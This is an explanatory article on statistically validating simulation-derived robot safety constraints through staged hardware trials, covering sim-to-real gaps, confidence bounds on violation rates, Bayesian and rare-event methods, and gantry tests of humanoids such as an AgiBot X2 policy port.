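# Statistical validation of simulation-derived safety constraints in staged robot hardware tests

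## Simulation-derived safety constraints and what a hardware trial can show

A robot's safety constraints are the conditions it must meet while it works, such as not falling, not hitting anything, and keeping its contact forces under a limit. Engineers often train a robot in simulation, where a fall does no damage, and they learn or check its safety constraints there too. For statistical validation, they then run the physical robot a limited number of times, usually in stages of rising risk, and use the results to judge whether the constraints still hold on the real machine and how confident they can be in that conclusion.

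Suppose a legged robot has to walk across a room. Its policy, the controller that maps what the robot senses to what it does, is a neural network trained by trial and error in a simulator. In a final check, the simulated robot crossed the simulated room a million times without falling. The engineers have time to test the real robot on a few hundred crossings at most.

The million runs put the simulator's fall rate below about three in a million at 95% confidence. They are much weaker evidence about the fall rate on hardware because of the sim-to-real gap, the difference between what the simulator predicts and what the hardware does. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025), a review, treats this gap as many smaller gaps, each caused by a physical mechanism that the simulator reproduces badly. More simulated runs do not close it. In *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*,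 Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025) write about self-driving cars, but their analysis also applies here. They divide the disagreement between simulated and real failure estimates into sampling error, which shrinks with more runs in simulation or in the real world, and the simulator's bias, which remains until someone improves the simulator.

The bias can hide an entire failure mode. *Simulator Adaptation for Sim-to-Real Learning of Legged Locomotion via Proprioceptive Distribution Matching* (2026) describes an attempt to fit a simulator to a real Digit humanoid. The robot consistently fell when operators commanded it to walk backward, and the fitting method found no simulator parameters that reproduced the fall. More runs in such a simulator provide no information about a fall it cannot produce.

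### What the engineers carry over

Engineers transfer the constraint to the hardware, along with the policy trained to satisfy it and, in some systems, a learned detector that raises an alarm when danger is near.

Before the first trial, engineers have to define what counts as a violation, meaning a run, or a moment in a run, that breaks the constraint. Even "do not fall" can be defined in different ways. *Riding the Wave* (2026), on a humanoid that balances on a trampoline, counts a fall when the robot tilts beyond roughly 45 degrees, when its pelvis comes within 0.35 m of the surface under it, or when any part other than the feet bears load. *Sample, Simulate, Select* (2026), which screens humanoid motions in simulation before they may run on hardware, allows a tilt of up to 60 degrees. It also judges sinking partly against the height required by the intended motion, because a plain height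 threshold would count every squat as a fall. A robot that tilts to 50 degrees and recovers has fallen by the first definition but may not have fallen by the second.

A policy can carry over behavior that worked only because of a simplification in the simulator. *Into My Arms* (2026) describes a robot that moves a body from a bed to a wheelchair. The simulated wheelchair was fixed in place, and some policies pushed hard against it to help place the body, which would have tipped over a real wheelchair. The team corrected this by enlarging the chair's collision shape in the simulator, so that the policies learned to keep clear of it.

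Detectors also inherit the simulator's errors. A humanoid cannot simply cut its power in an emergency, because it would collapse. It has to switch to a fallback controller that brings it to a stable stance. In *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a network to predict, from moment to moment, whether such a stop would succeed. When they raised the floor friction in simulation, the share of unsafe states that the network recognised fell from 88.8% to 74.7%. On five held-out trajectories from a real Unitree G1 humanoid, it recognised 94.1% of the unsafe states and 70.0% of the safe ones. To label these states, the team recorded them on the real robot, replayed them in simulation and executed the emergency stop there. The percentages therefore do not show whether a real stop on a real floor ends the way the simulated one did.

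How well a detector transfers from simulation to hardware may depend on how much raw sensor data it processes. *SafeLoop* (2026) returns a robot arm to an earlier safe position when it predicts a hazard. The team had to use labelled real images to retrain the part that estimates risk from camera images, but the part that decides when to turn back worked on hardware unchanged.

### Why success at the task is weak evidence of safety

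In *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks*, a survey of robots that handle objects, Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) argue that engineers should treat the reality gap as a problem of safety evidence as well as performance. A policy may place objects as accurately on hardware as it did in simulation but exceed its force limits. It may still avoid collisions but lose the margin it needs to recover from a disturbance, or finish its tasks while its safety interventions come too late. Similarly, the walking robot might cross the real room in the usual time but with harder footfalls and stumbles that it barely catches, and an engineer who measured only the crossing time would miss these problems.

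Training rewards progress but usually gives no reward for unused safety margin, so a well-trained policy tends to operate close to its safety limits. A small error in the simulated friction may then slow the real robot only slightly but still push it over a limit.

The survey argues the point in general terms. As, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *SPiDR*, measured it on a Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot. They trained some policies with domain randomization, the common practice of varying the simulator's physical parameters during training so that the policy does not depend on any one setting. They trained others with their own method, which adds a penalty wherever the varied simulators disagree about what will happen next. In ten hardware trials per policy, the domain-randomized policies broke a safety constraint that they had satisfied in simulation, and the penalised policies kept it. Task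 performance fell by a comparable amount for both, so nobody could have told them apart from their task scores. Part of the explanation is that domain randomization averages over many simulated worlds, and a policy can stay within its safety budget on average while exceeding it in the one world that exists. (The constraint in this experiment is itself an average, a limit on expected accumulated cost. A policy that meets it may still have bad runs.)

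A robot can also remain safe on hardware when its task success drops. *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (2026) reports 500 real trials of a wheeled Clearpath Jackal robot, in which task success fell from 98.3% in simulation to 90.0% while the safety rate stayed at about 99%. The policy was deliberately cautious and the laboratory matched the simulated layout, so the result may not generalize well. Still, engineers cannot take high task success as evidence that a robot is safe, or low task success as evidence that it is unsafe, so they have to measure safety separately on the hardware.

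Kim and colleagues also distinguish empirical evidence from statistical evidence. Empirical evidence is a record of what happened in the observed runs. Statistical evidence is a probability statement, such as a bound on the failure rate, that holds only under stated assumptions. Ten crossings without a fall are empirical evidence. Turning them into statistical evidence requires a statistical procedure and assumptions about how the crossings came about.

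### The stages of testing

Engineers usually test a new policy in stages before running it on an open floor. Each stage replaces more of the simulation with real hardware or conditions and makes a failure more expensive. The details vary between laboratories.

Because everything in simulation is a model, some teams add a second simulator with a different physics engine. In *Perception-and-action system for humanoid robot task execution in construction* (2026), only the motions that passed in the second engine went on to the real robot. This check catches a policy that depends on the quirks of one engine, but it cannot catch an error that both engines share.

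The next stage is a bench test, either processor-in-the-loop or hardware-in-the-loop, in which the robot's own control electronics run the real software while the body remains simulated. *Physical AI* (2026) notes that these tests expose processor and scheduling effects, which an ordinary simulation leaves out and which can determine whether a policy transfers. *LoComposition* (2026) compared two walking policies for a quadruped. The policy that mastered harder terrain in simulation was no stronger on hardware. Adding a control delay of 20 milliseconds to the simulator nearly tripled that policy's velocity error, but increased the other's by little more than a third. A bench test can reveal such a delay without risk to the robot. Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo (2026), in *AI Sandboxes*, accept bench results as evidence that real code, devices and timing work together, but not, on their own, as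 evidence of behaviour in the field.

The physical robot then moves under restraint. A humanoid usually hangs from a slack rope on an overhead frame, or gantry, and the rope alters the experiment. In *HAFO* (2025), a baseline controller responded to ordinary rope swing with violent corrections, as if the robot were losing its balance. *SLIM* (2025), which mounted an arm on a quadruped, first tested the arm alone on a tabletop and the quadruped without its arm, then kept the combined machine on a leash until the policy had become more reliable. *Learning Robot Policies for Whole-Body Mobility Assistance via Dynamic Human Motion Generation* (2026) describes a robot that helps people stand up, which was first tested on a manikin. The robot's arms did not reliably reach the height they needed, so the team fine-tuned the policy on five real demonstrations, about six and a half minutes of data,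 before a person took part.

In the next stage, the robot runs without the restraint, behind a fence or in a room without bystanders. These trials resemble real use much more closely, but few are usually run. *Hiking in the Wild* (2026), for example, ran ten for each combination of terrain and gait it evaluated on a humanoid. In the last stage, the robot does its actual work while an operator watches, ready to press the emergency stop. *LoComposition* counts any manual intervention as a failure. That rule is sensible here too, because otherwise a fall that the operator prevented would count as a safe run.

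For statistical purposes, a hardware trial is one run of a fixed policy on the physical robot under recorded conditions. Engineers therefore cannot simply add up the clean runs from all these stages. If a robot makes twenty crossings attached to a rope and ten without one, only the ten count as free crossings, because the rope changes the conditions. Runs of an old policy don't count towards a new one either, so when the team fine-tuned the standing-assistance robot, the count for the resulting policy started at zero.

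### What a bound on the violation rate means

Most of these trials are meant to estimate the violation rate, which is the probability that a run drawn from the operating distribution contains a violation. The operating distribution describes the starting states, tasks and surroundings that the robot will meet, and how often it will meet each. Zhao and colleagues call it the operational profile, a term from software engineering, and distinguish it from an operational design domain, which lists the permitted conditions without their frequencies.

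The violation rate depends heavily on how often the robot meets each condition. Suppose the walking robot falls in one crossing out of ten on wet tile and never falls anywhere else. With the same policy, its violation rate is 1% in an office where wet tile makes up a tenth of its crossings and 5% in a restaurant kitchen where wet tile makes up half. A difference like this between the conditions in testing and those in use is called a distribution shift.

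A count of falls also discards information. A run that reaches a tilt of 44 degrees and one that never passes 5 both count as "no fall". A safety metric, such as the largest tilt or the smallest distance to a pedestrian, measures how far each run stayed from violation.

Most of the statistics also require independent trials, meaning that the outcome of one run does not change the probabilities for the next. Simulators meet this condition easily by starting each run from a fresh random state, but hardware often does not. Motors heat up, for instance, and the *SLIM* team monitored their temperature and took breaks when necessary. Fifty crossings in one afternoon from the same mark on the same tile provide less evidence than fifty independent ones, though how much less is hard to say. Zhao and colleagues add that the usual models assume a constant failure probability, which a software update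 or a changing environment can alter.

Even when trials are independent, observing no failures does not show that the true failure rate is zero. *Zero-shot Whole-Body Manipulation with a Large-Scale Soft Robotic Torso* (2025) reports no tips in 25 hardware trials and a 2.5% tip rate in 1,000 simulated trials. A robot with a true tip rate of 2.5% would complete 25 independent trials without tipping slightly more than half the time, so the result does not show that the hardware is safer than the simulation. The paper rightly attributes the difference to the smaller hardware sample.

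For this reason engineers report an upper confidence bound instead of the raw count. Suppose they conclude, with 95% confidence, that the walking robot falls in at most 1% of runs. The 1% is an upper bound on the robot's violation rate, so a robot that makes 200 crossings a day could still fall twice a day on average. The 95% confidence level describes the procedure that produced the bound. If the engineers repeated the whole test campaign many times, the procedure would give a true statement in at least 95% of the campaigns. The confidence level is not the share of runs without a fall, or the probability that this robot's rate is below 1%. Calculating that probability requires a Bayesian analysis, which starts from a stated prior belief about the rate. For the same data, a higher confidence level gives a higher bound. The same 300 crossings without a fall support a bound of 1% at 95% confidence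 or about 1.5% at 99%.

When reading any result of this kind, it helps to ask what the testers sampled, what they bounded, and which assumption links the two to real use. For the million simulated crossings, the testers sampled runs in a modelled room and bounded the simulated fall rate. Applying that bound to real use assumes that the real robot falls no more often than the simulated one. For 300 crossings of a laboratory floor without a fall, they sampled one robot on one floor over a few days and bounded its fall rate there. Applying this second bound doesn't rely on the simulator, but it assumes that the crossings were independent and that later floors will resemble the laboratory's, so a robot meant for a restaurant kitchen would need trials on wet tile.

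## How many violation-free trials a bound needs

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND Corporation report, calculates how far self-driving cars would have to drive without a fatality to show, with 95% confidence, that their fatality rate is no worse than that of human drivers. Based on the 2013 US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, the cars would have to drive 275 million miles. This would take 100 cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour. Later work on how much testing a safety claim needs often starts from this calculation.

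The derivation is short. Suppose each mile carries the same probability p of a fatality, whatever happened on the miles before. The probability of driving n miles without one is then (1 − p)^n. To rule out a rate of p at 95% confidence, n has to be so large that a car with that rate would complete all n miles without a fatality at most 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05, and therefore n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

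If p is 1.09 per 100 million, n is 275 million. The same formula works for robots if n is the number of hardware trials and p is the violation rate per trial.

| Violation rate to rule out | Violation-free trials at 95% confidence | Violation-free trials at 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 44 |
| 5% | 59 | 90 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 46,050 |

If the walking robot fell in 1% of its crossings, it would have a slightly less than 5% chance of completing 299 crossings without a fall. If engineers see 299 crossings without a fall, then either the robot's fall rate is below 1% or they have seen a result that had less than a 5% chance of happening.

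A shortcut called the rule of three gives nearly the same numbers. The logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p, so n is about 3/p. The upper bound on the violation rate after n violation-free trials is therefore about 3/n. For the soft-torso robot, which did not tip in 25 hardware trials, the rule gives a bound of 12% and the exact formula gives 11.3%. Ten violation-free trials, a common number in robotics papers, give an exact bound of 26%.

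These calculations all depend on a constant rate and independent trials. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 mailing-list exchange, the safety engineer Phil Koopman called the RAND paper dated because later work has explored many limits of such a calculation. The respondent defended the paper's conclusion for the crude question of deaths or injuries per mile.

### When a trial ends in a violation

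A robot's true violation rate must be far below the claimed limit for it to have a good chance of passing a zero-violation test. If the true rate were 0.5%, half the permitted 1%, the robot would complete 299 trials without a violation only 22% of the time. Even at 0.1%, it would fail about one time in four.

Engineers can allow for this by using the Clopper-Pearson bound, which also covers tests with violations. For k violations in n trials, the upper bound is the rate p at which the probability of seeing k or fewer violations is exactly 5%. With no violations, this is the formula above. With one, it becomes

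(1 − p)^n + n·p·(1 − p)^(n−1) = 0.05

The first term is the probability of no violations and the second is the probability of exactly one. Solving for n shows that with one violation, a 5% bound takes 93 trials instead of 59, and a 1% bound takes 473 instead of 299. A second violation raises the number of trials needed for a 1% bound to 628.

A test of 473 trials that allows one violation is more likely to pass a good robot than a test of 299 trials that allows none. A robot with a true violation rate of 0.1% passes the longer test 92% of the time and the shorter one 74% of the time. But the team has to choose its test before it starts. If it plans 299 trials and extends the test to 473 only after seeing a violation, a robot with a true rate of 1% passes 7.6% of the time instead of 5%, because it gets two chances. Stopping a test early needs its own correction. If the engineers change the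 policy to fix the fault, the count starts again at zero.

Estimating a rate takes far more trials than bounding it. Kalra and Paddock calculated that measuring a fatality rate to within 20%, at 95% confidence, takes about 96 fatalities, or 8.8 billion miles at the fatality rate of human drivers. For a robot that violates a constraint in 1% of trials, the same precision would take about 9,600 trials.

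### Counting hours instead of runs

For robots that walk all day rather than in separate runs, engineers can bound the number of falls per hour. If falls occur at a constant rate λ, the probability of t hours without one is e^(−λt), and setting this to 0.05 gives t ≈ 2.996/λ. To show with 95% confidence that a robot falls at most once per 1,000 hours on average, a team therefore needs about 2,996 hours without a fall. Ten robots each working eight hours a day would take a little over 37 days.

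This calculation uses the Poisson model, as does the worked example in the automotive safety standard ISO 21448. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) lists the model's assumptions: events do not coincide, they are independent of each other, and their expected number grows in proportion to the exposure. Under these assumptions, one robot walking for 3,000 hours is equivalent to 3,000 robots walking for one hour each. They are not equivalent on real hardware, where some faults appear only after long use. In the 37-day test, each robot walks for about 300 hours, so the test would miss a joint that works loose after 500 hours.

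*Real-World Humanoid Locomotion with Reinforcement Learning* (Radosavovic, Xiao and colleagues, 2023) describes a Digit humanoid that walked outdoors under a neural network trained entirely in simulation. The researchers report observing no falls over "one week of full-day testing in outdoor environments" and being comfortable running the robot without a safety gantry. They give no hours, distance or number of runs, so calculating a bound requires guessing the walking time. Seven eight-hour days would be 56 hours, which is probably generous, since a robot tested all day does not walk the whole time. If the policy stayed the same all week, 56 hours without a fall would put the fall rate below about one in 19 hours at 95% confidence. Lowering that bound to one fall in 1,000 hours would take more than a year of such weeks, all without a fall.

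The bound also applies only to where the robot walked, on plazas, sidewalks, running tracks and grass, some of them wet. The team compared controllers on loose planks only in simulation because they feared damaging the robot, and they note that a very strong pull on a cable attached to the robot can make it fall. The week without a fall is strong evidence that a policy trained in simulation can walk outdoors, but it did not include some of the conditions in which a fall was most likely.

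### Several constraints at once

A robot usually has to meet several safety constraints. Suppose engineers want to show that the violation rate for each of five constraints is below 1%. At 95% confidence, each bound has up to a 5% chance of being wrong, so the chance that at least one is wrong can reach 25%. To keep that total at 5%, the engineers can allow each bound a 1% chance of error. Each constraint then needs 459 trials without a violation, and the same 459 trials can be used for all five.

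Alternatively, the engineers can treat a violation of any constraint as one event. Then 299 trials without a violation show at 95% confidence that at most 1% of runs violate at least one constraint. If no violations occur, this approach needs fewer trials and gives a stronger result, since five separate bounds of 1% limit the combined rate only to 5%.

Separate bounds are more useful when the robot often violates a minor constraint. If it slightly exceeds a force limit in 10 of 459 runs but never falls, the separate analysis still bounds its fall rate at 1%. The combined analysis only bounds the rate of runs with any violation at about 3.7%. Engineers have to choose between the two analyses before seeing the results.

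### Extrapolating from near misses

Several methods can reduce the number of hardware trials, but each adds an assumption. Betschinske and colleagues reviewed such methods for driver-assistance systems and found that all had missing links or other substantial shortcomings, and that none could fully replace field tests.

Extreme value theory uses a safety metric, such as the largest tilt in each run, instead of a count. Engineers fit a curve to the metric's most dangerous values and extend it to the point of violation. *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026), a review, describes studies that did this with near misses recorded by drones, fixed cameras and self-driving cars.

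In one common version, the engineers pick a threshold u and look only at the runs that pass it. Among those runs, the probability that the metric also passes a more dangerous value x is approximately

(1 + ξ(x − u)/σ)^(−1/ξ)

where σ sets the scale of the tail and ξ its shape. A larger ξ means a heavier tail. Multiplying this by the share of runs that pass u gives the estimated violation rate. *Road safety of passing maneuvers* (2018) uses a tail of this form to estimate the probability of a collision when one vehicle passes another.

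Suppose that 30 of 300 crossings tilt the walking robot past 25 degrees, that a tilt of 45 degrees counts as a fall, and that the fitted scale is 4 degrees. If the shape is zero, the tail shrinks exponentially and the estimated fall rate is 0.07%. If the shape is 0.2, the estimate is 0.3%. If the shape is −0.2, the tail ends at exactly 45 degrees and the estimate is zero. Thirty runs are too few to determine which estimate is right, because the standard error of the shape is almost 0.2.

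The method also assumes that violations differ from near misses only in degree. A walking robot can recover from a small tilt by taking a step, but beyond some angle it falls. A curve fitted to the recoveries can't be used to locate that tipping point. Distance to a pedestrian has no such tipping point, so it probably suits the method better.

*Real-time risk estimation for active road safety* (2024) tested a model of this kind on sensor data from Waymo's self-driving cars. The researchers fitted it to part of the data and compared its predictions with the near misses in the rest. The model predicted too many severe near misses and too few mild ones, which means its tail was too heavy. That is a safer mistake than too light a tail, which would understate the collision rate. Collisions are usually too rare in the data to reveal that error.

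### Starting from prior evidence

Engineers usually know something about the robot before a hardware test. A Bayesian analysis can use that knowledge, but it normally needs a complete prior, which is a probability distribution over all possible violation rates. Few people could justify a complete prior, and the result depends heavily on the prior when the trials contain no violations.

Conservative Bayesian inference asks for less. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, require an engineering goal ε, which is a failure rate well below the claim, and a confidence θ that the system already meets this goal. They also set a floor, the lowest failure rate that the technology could achieve. Many priors fit these statements, and the method uses the one that is least favourable to the claim. For a test without failures, that prior places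 probability θ exactly at the goal and the rest only just above the claimed bound p. After n clean trials, the probability that the rate is within the bound is then at least

θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n]

For the RAND question, they set a goal of making cars 100 times safer than human drivers. An assessor who is already 90% confident that the cars meet this goal needs 69 million miles without a fatality instead of 275 million. One who is 10% confident needs 476 million.

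For a robot with a claimed bound of 1% and a goal of 0.1%, the same formula gives 83 trials at 90% prior confidence, 326 at 50% and 569 at 10%, compared with 299 from the plain count. (The 95% here is a Bayesian probability, not a confidence level.)

The saving therefore comes from the prior confidence, and a robot team may struggle to justify 90%. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing this confidence on the record of similar systems that passed similar checks, and on verifying simple backup systems, such as one that brings a car to a safe stop. For a policy trained in simulation, the main evidence before hardware testing is often the simulation itself. Using it to justify the prior assumes much of what the hardware trials are meant to test. A better basis would be how many earlier policies that passed the same simulated checks also met the goal on hardware.

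A single violation sharply increases the number of trials the method needs. If the floor is one violation in a million trials, the number rises from 83 to about 990, whereas the plain count rises only from 299 to 473. Under the least favourable prior after a violation, a robot that meets its goal is almost perfect, so the violation is strong evidence that this robot does not meet it. The method also never supports a bound below the engineering goal, however long the robot runs without a violation.

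Zhao and colleagues also calculate how many more miles the cars need if they move to another city after those 69 million miles. If the assessor is 99% confident that the new city is no more dangerous than the first, the cars need another 19 million miles. At 80% confidence they need another 170 million, more than the first city required. A robot team that moves from a laboratory to a kitchen faces the same problem, and a vague belief that the two are similar may not reduce the number of trials it needs.

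Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, studied software that decides when a car should intervene. Such software can fail by intervening needlessly or by missing a real danger. They found that when a log does not distinguish these two failures, assessors can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions even if they try to use the log conservatively. They also describe confidence bootstrapping, which fits staged testing well. Operators start with a small deployment, use its record to bound the chance of failure over a limited future period, and expand the deployment as the record grows.

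### Searching a simulator for rare failures

Rare-event simulation reduces the number of simulated runs needed to estimate a low failure rate. To estimate a failure rate of one in 100,000 with a standard error of 20%, ordinary random simulation needs about 2.5 million runs, most of which contain no failure. Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues used 50,000 to 100,000 runs for failure rates of this order in *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (2020).

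The algorithm starts with ordinary scenarios and moves in steps towards dangerous ones. In each step, it keeps more of the scenarios with a low safety score and adjusts them to lower the score further. It also estimates how much rarer the new scenarios are than the previous ones. Multiplying these ratios gives the overall failure rate, so five ratios of one in ten give a rate of one in 100,000. The ratios are accurate only if neighbouring steps overlap, so a neural network reshapes the distributions to bring them closer together.

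The team tested this on a simulated rocket landing in gusty wind, where the true failure rate was about 2.3 in 100,000. With the same number of simulator calls, the typical error was about 105% of the true rate for ordinary sampling and about 10% for their method. The gain was smaller on a toy problem in which a car has to climb a hill, where the failures formed a thin, irregular region and the typical error fell from 49% to 31%. The car's controller had been formally verified for every start from rest in a set range, but it failed in 1.6 of 100,000 runs when the team added a small random starting speed.

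The example shows how much the answer depends on the assumed distribution of scenarios. Sinha and colleagues assume that this distribution is known and warn that a mismatch with the real one could lead to overconfidence. The simulator also has to be accurate. It doesn't reproduce Digit's backward falls, so any sampling method would estimate their rate as zero. Rare-event simulation therefore puts no bound on the hardware's violation rate unless engineers correct the simulated estimate with hardware runs, as the control-variate method does. They can still use simulation to choose which conditions to try first on the real robot. For the rocket, most failures came from gusts at high and medium altitude.

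### Random trials or chosen scenarios

With few trials available, engineers may prefer to test the conditions that worry them most. The car industry calls this scenario-based testing, as opposed to mileage-based testing, in which situations occur as often as they do in normal driving. Zhao and colleagues (2025) conclude that neither is always better.

In one model, a system has a single fault, which engineers find and repair if a test triggers it. If the fault causes a failure in a share q of ordinary situations, t random tests miss it with probability (1 − q)^t. If each chosen scenario triggers it with probability d, t of them miss it with probability (1 − d)^t. Choosing scenarios therefore helps only if d is larger than q, meaning the engineers have guessed well about where the fault lies.

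Suppose the walking robot falls only on wet tile, in one of every ten wet-tile crossings, and the engineers divide 50 trials equally among ten kinds of floor. The five trials on wet tile have a 59% chance of missing the fault. If the engineers instead drew all 50 trials at random from the crossings the robot would make in a given building, the chance of missing it would depend on how much of the floor was wet tile. It would be 8% in the restaurant kitchen, where half of the crossings are on wet tile, and about 60% in the office, where a tenth are. In a building where 2% are, it would be 90%, so dividing the trials equally would work much better there.

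The comparison concerns finding faults, which is a separate task from bounding the violation rate. The formulas for violation-free trials bound that rate only if the trials follow the operating distribution. If engineers choose the scenarios instead, they have to estimate the violation rate for each kind of floor and weight each rate by how often the robot will walk on that floor.

### Testing whether a simulator estimates risk well enough

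Zhao and colleagues also propose a measure of simulator quality called risk estimation fidelity. A simulator has it if, with a stated confidence, the failure rates estimated from simulated and real runs differ by less than a chosen tolerance.

In their invented example, a car has 17 near misses in 500 real scenarios (3.4%) and 45 in 2,000 simulated ones (2.25%). The two rates may differ by at most two percentage points. Allowing for sampling error, they calculate an 83% probability that the true difference is within that limit, but they require 95%. Doubling the number of simulated runs raises the probability only to 91%. After the engineers improve the simulator, it produces 58 near misses in 2,000 runs and meets the 95% requirement. They then run 50,000 scenarios in it and get a 95% confidence interval for the near-miss rate of about 2.7% to 3.0%.

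That interval describes the simulator's near-miss rate. The 500 real scenarios alone give a range of about 1.8% to 5.0% for the real rate, and the extra simulated runs can narrow that range only with separate evidence that the simulator is accurate.

Rare violations cause a more serious problem. If a robot has no violations in 299 real trials and none in 100,000 simulated ones, both estimated rates are zero, so the simulator would pass even if it could not reproduce the robot's most likely fall. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that a small real sample will usually contain no failures when the true rate is very low, and that the test may then certify an inaccurate simulator. They would like a version that treats the two directions of error differently, because a simulated failure that never happens on the road is tolerable, while a real hazard missing from the simulation can be catastrophic.

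## Gantry and tether trials of humanoid robots

To use the formulas for violation-free trials, engineers must know whether each run ended in a violation. When a humanoid runs under a gantry, the rope may prevent a fall or slightly support the robot without anyone noticing, so engineers often can't tell how the run would have ended on an open floor. They can still find many faults in gantry runs, but they learn much less about how often the robot will fall without the rope.

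### How a rope changes balance

A standing humanoid has a high centre of mass above two small feet, and it stays upright only because its motors keep correcting its posture. Atkeson, Babu and colleagues (2015), in *No Falls, No Resets*, used a simple model of this to predict falls. Leaving out their correction for errors in the robot's modelled mass, the model is

c̈ = (c + F·z/(m·g) − p)·g/z

where c is the horizontal position of the centre of mass, c̈ is its acceleration and z is its height. The centre of pressure, p, is the point under the feet where the floor's upward push acts. F is any horizontal force from outside, m is the robot's mass and g is gravity.

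Without an outside force, a humanoid's centre of mass accelerates away from p, the centre of pressure under its feet, and the acceleration grows with the distance between them. The robot balances by shifting p with its ankles or by taking a step. Once the centre of mass has passed the edge of the feet, its distance from that edge doubles about every 0.2 seconds if the centre of mass is 0.7 m above the ground. Without power, a humanoid collapses because its knees fold and it can't step to recover its balance.

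Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* describes a related problem with the company's Digit humanoid, which fell when communication failed with a safety controller the company had added outside the robot. The company later added a category 1 stop, which brings the robot to a controlled standstill before cutting power.

A slack rope exerts almost no force until the robot drops far enough to pull it tight. A taut rope carries part of the robot's weight, so the feet land more softly. They also press less firmly on the floor, which makes them slip more easily under a sideways force. A taut rope also pulls sideways whenever the robot is not directly below the anchor. A sideways pull of F has the same effect on balance as moving the centre of mass by F·z/(m·g). For a 40 kg humanoid with its centre of mass 0.7 m above the floor, a pull of 20 N is equivalent to a shift of 3.6 cm, which is large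 for a foot that may be only 10 cm wide.

A pull from the rope can steady a leaning robot or tip a balanced one. The rope also caused trouble in the HAFO experiments, where a controller misclassified ordinary rope swing as a loss of balance. A robot may therefore fall more or less often on a rope than without one.

### The AgiBot X2 port

SONIC is NVIDIA's whole-body policy for humanoids, which moves the robot's joints so that it copies a recorded human motion. NVIDIA developed it on the Unitree G1. Claude Opus, Chekuri and colleagues, in *Porting NVIDIA Sonic to the AgiBot X2 Ultra*, describe how they moved it in 2026 to a humanoid with a different build. (The first-named author is an AI model.)

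The team trained the policy in one simulator, IsaacLab, and checked it in another, MuJoCo. The first policy did well in IsaacLab but fell in MuJoCo after 2.4 seconds on average. The team found three mistakes in the models and software, but only after spending weeks adjusting contact and motor settings because the problem looked like a difference in physics.

One mistake was in how the feet were modelled. IsaacLab modelled each foot as a single solid shape, while MuJoCo used a cluster of small spheres. The team tested the effect of this difference by giving the robot in IsaacLab the spherical feet. A policy that had completed all its test motions in IsaacLab before the change completed only 49% of each motion on average after it.

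The deployment software also sent the six numbers that tell the policy the desired heading in the wrong order, so the simulated robot set off in the wrong direction. The team's automatic checks had missed this because they used summaries of the numbers that did not depend on order. Standing motions did not reveal the mistake either, because they do not require the robot to follow a heading. After a one-line correction, the same policy lasted 12.2 seconds instead of 2.2 on a test walk.

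The last mistake was in a small piece of code that should have converted data from one layout to another but did the reverse conversion. The software on each side of this code had passed its own tests. After the team corrected all three mistakes and retrained the policy, the simulated robot reached the 30-second limit in every test. If the team had gone to hardware earlier, it could easily have blamed the resulting falls on poor training or the sim-to-real gap.

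Before each live run on the real robot, a preflight script checks that the joints are near their expected positions and almost still, the body is upright, and no other program is sending commands to the motors. The limit on body movement must be loose enough to allow for swaying on the gantry. The team also rehearses the whole procedure with joint stiffness and damping set to zero, so the motors produce no torque, and starts the live run only after a clean rehearsal. During the run, a watchdog checks the robot's tilt at every control step and switches to a fixed holding pose if the tilt is too large.

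The hardware runs exposed problems that the simulator had not shown. AgiBot's own motion controller and the new policy briefly sent conflicting commands when one took over from the other, and the motors whirred for about 1.6 seconds. The team reduced this to 0.2 seconds. It also found that a safety limit on the joint targets was constantly restricting the wrists and part of the shoulders. The log did not show this because it recorded the policy's output before the limit was applied. The team raised the limit from 0.30 to 0.80 radians, so runs before and after that change need to be counted separately.

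#### What the team measured

The team made three recordings of the real robot with the gantry strap attached, and repeated each motion in MuJoCo with the same policy and settings. In a 96-second sequence of arm gestures, the simulated and real joint angles differed by 3.9° (root-mean-square). The difference was 5.0° for a 44-second walk that returned to its starting point and 7.3° for a 15-second walk with a turn. The paper also reports 4.7° for the 15-second walk with part of the recording removed, but it is inconsistent about which part.

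In the shorter walk, the simulated and real robots' leg movements matched well, but the robots ended up facing directions 166° apart. The simulated robot could turn freely, while the strap restrained the real one. The difference in heading could come from the strap or from an error in the simulated feet or floor, and the recordings are not enough to determine which. On the longer walk, both robots finished within three degrees of their starting heading, so the strap doesn't always stop the robot from turning.

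The end of each recording is more worrying, because the simulated robot fell there in all three. When the policy switches off, the software takes two seconds to move the joints to a standing pose, without any balance control, and the falls happened during this move. The real robot stayed up, but the gantry was supporting it. After the gestures, it settled within a few degrees of vertical. Nobody knows whether it would have fallen on an open floor, but a log of the hardware runs alone would show three runs without a fall.

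The result also casts doubt on the tilt watchdog. If moving to a fixed pose cannot keep the simulated robot standing after a quiet sequence of gestures, it is unlikely to save a robot that is already tipping over.

Claude Opus and colleagues conclude that the recordings support only the simulator's joint geometry, torso mass, position control and orientation sensing. They list foot contact, friction, free balance, motor limits and sensor noise as unvalidated, and say that engineers must check these before making any claim about untethered operation. They propose bench tests without a policy to separate the effect of the strap from errors in the simulated physics. In one, the robot would sway passively under the same restraint in simulation and on hardware.

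The three recordings provide almost no information about the fall rate. Even if all of them counted as clean, independent runs of the same task, the 95% upper confidence bound on the fall rate under the gantry would be 63%.

### Bringing up a Unitree G1 step by step

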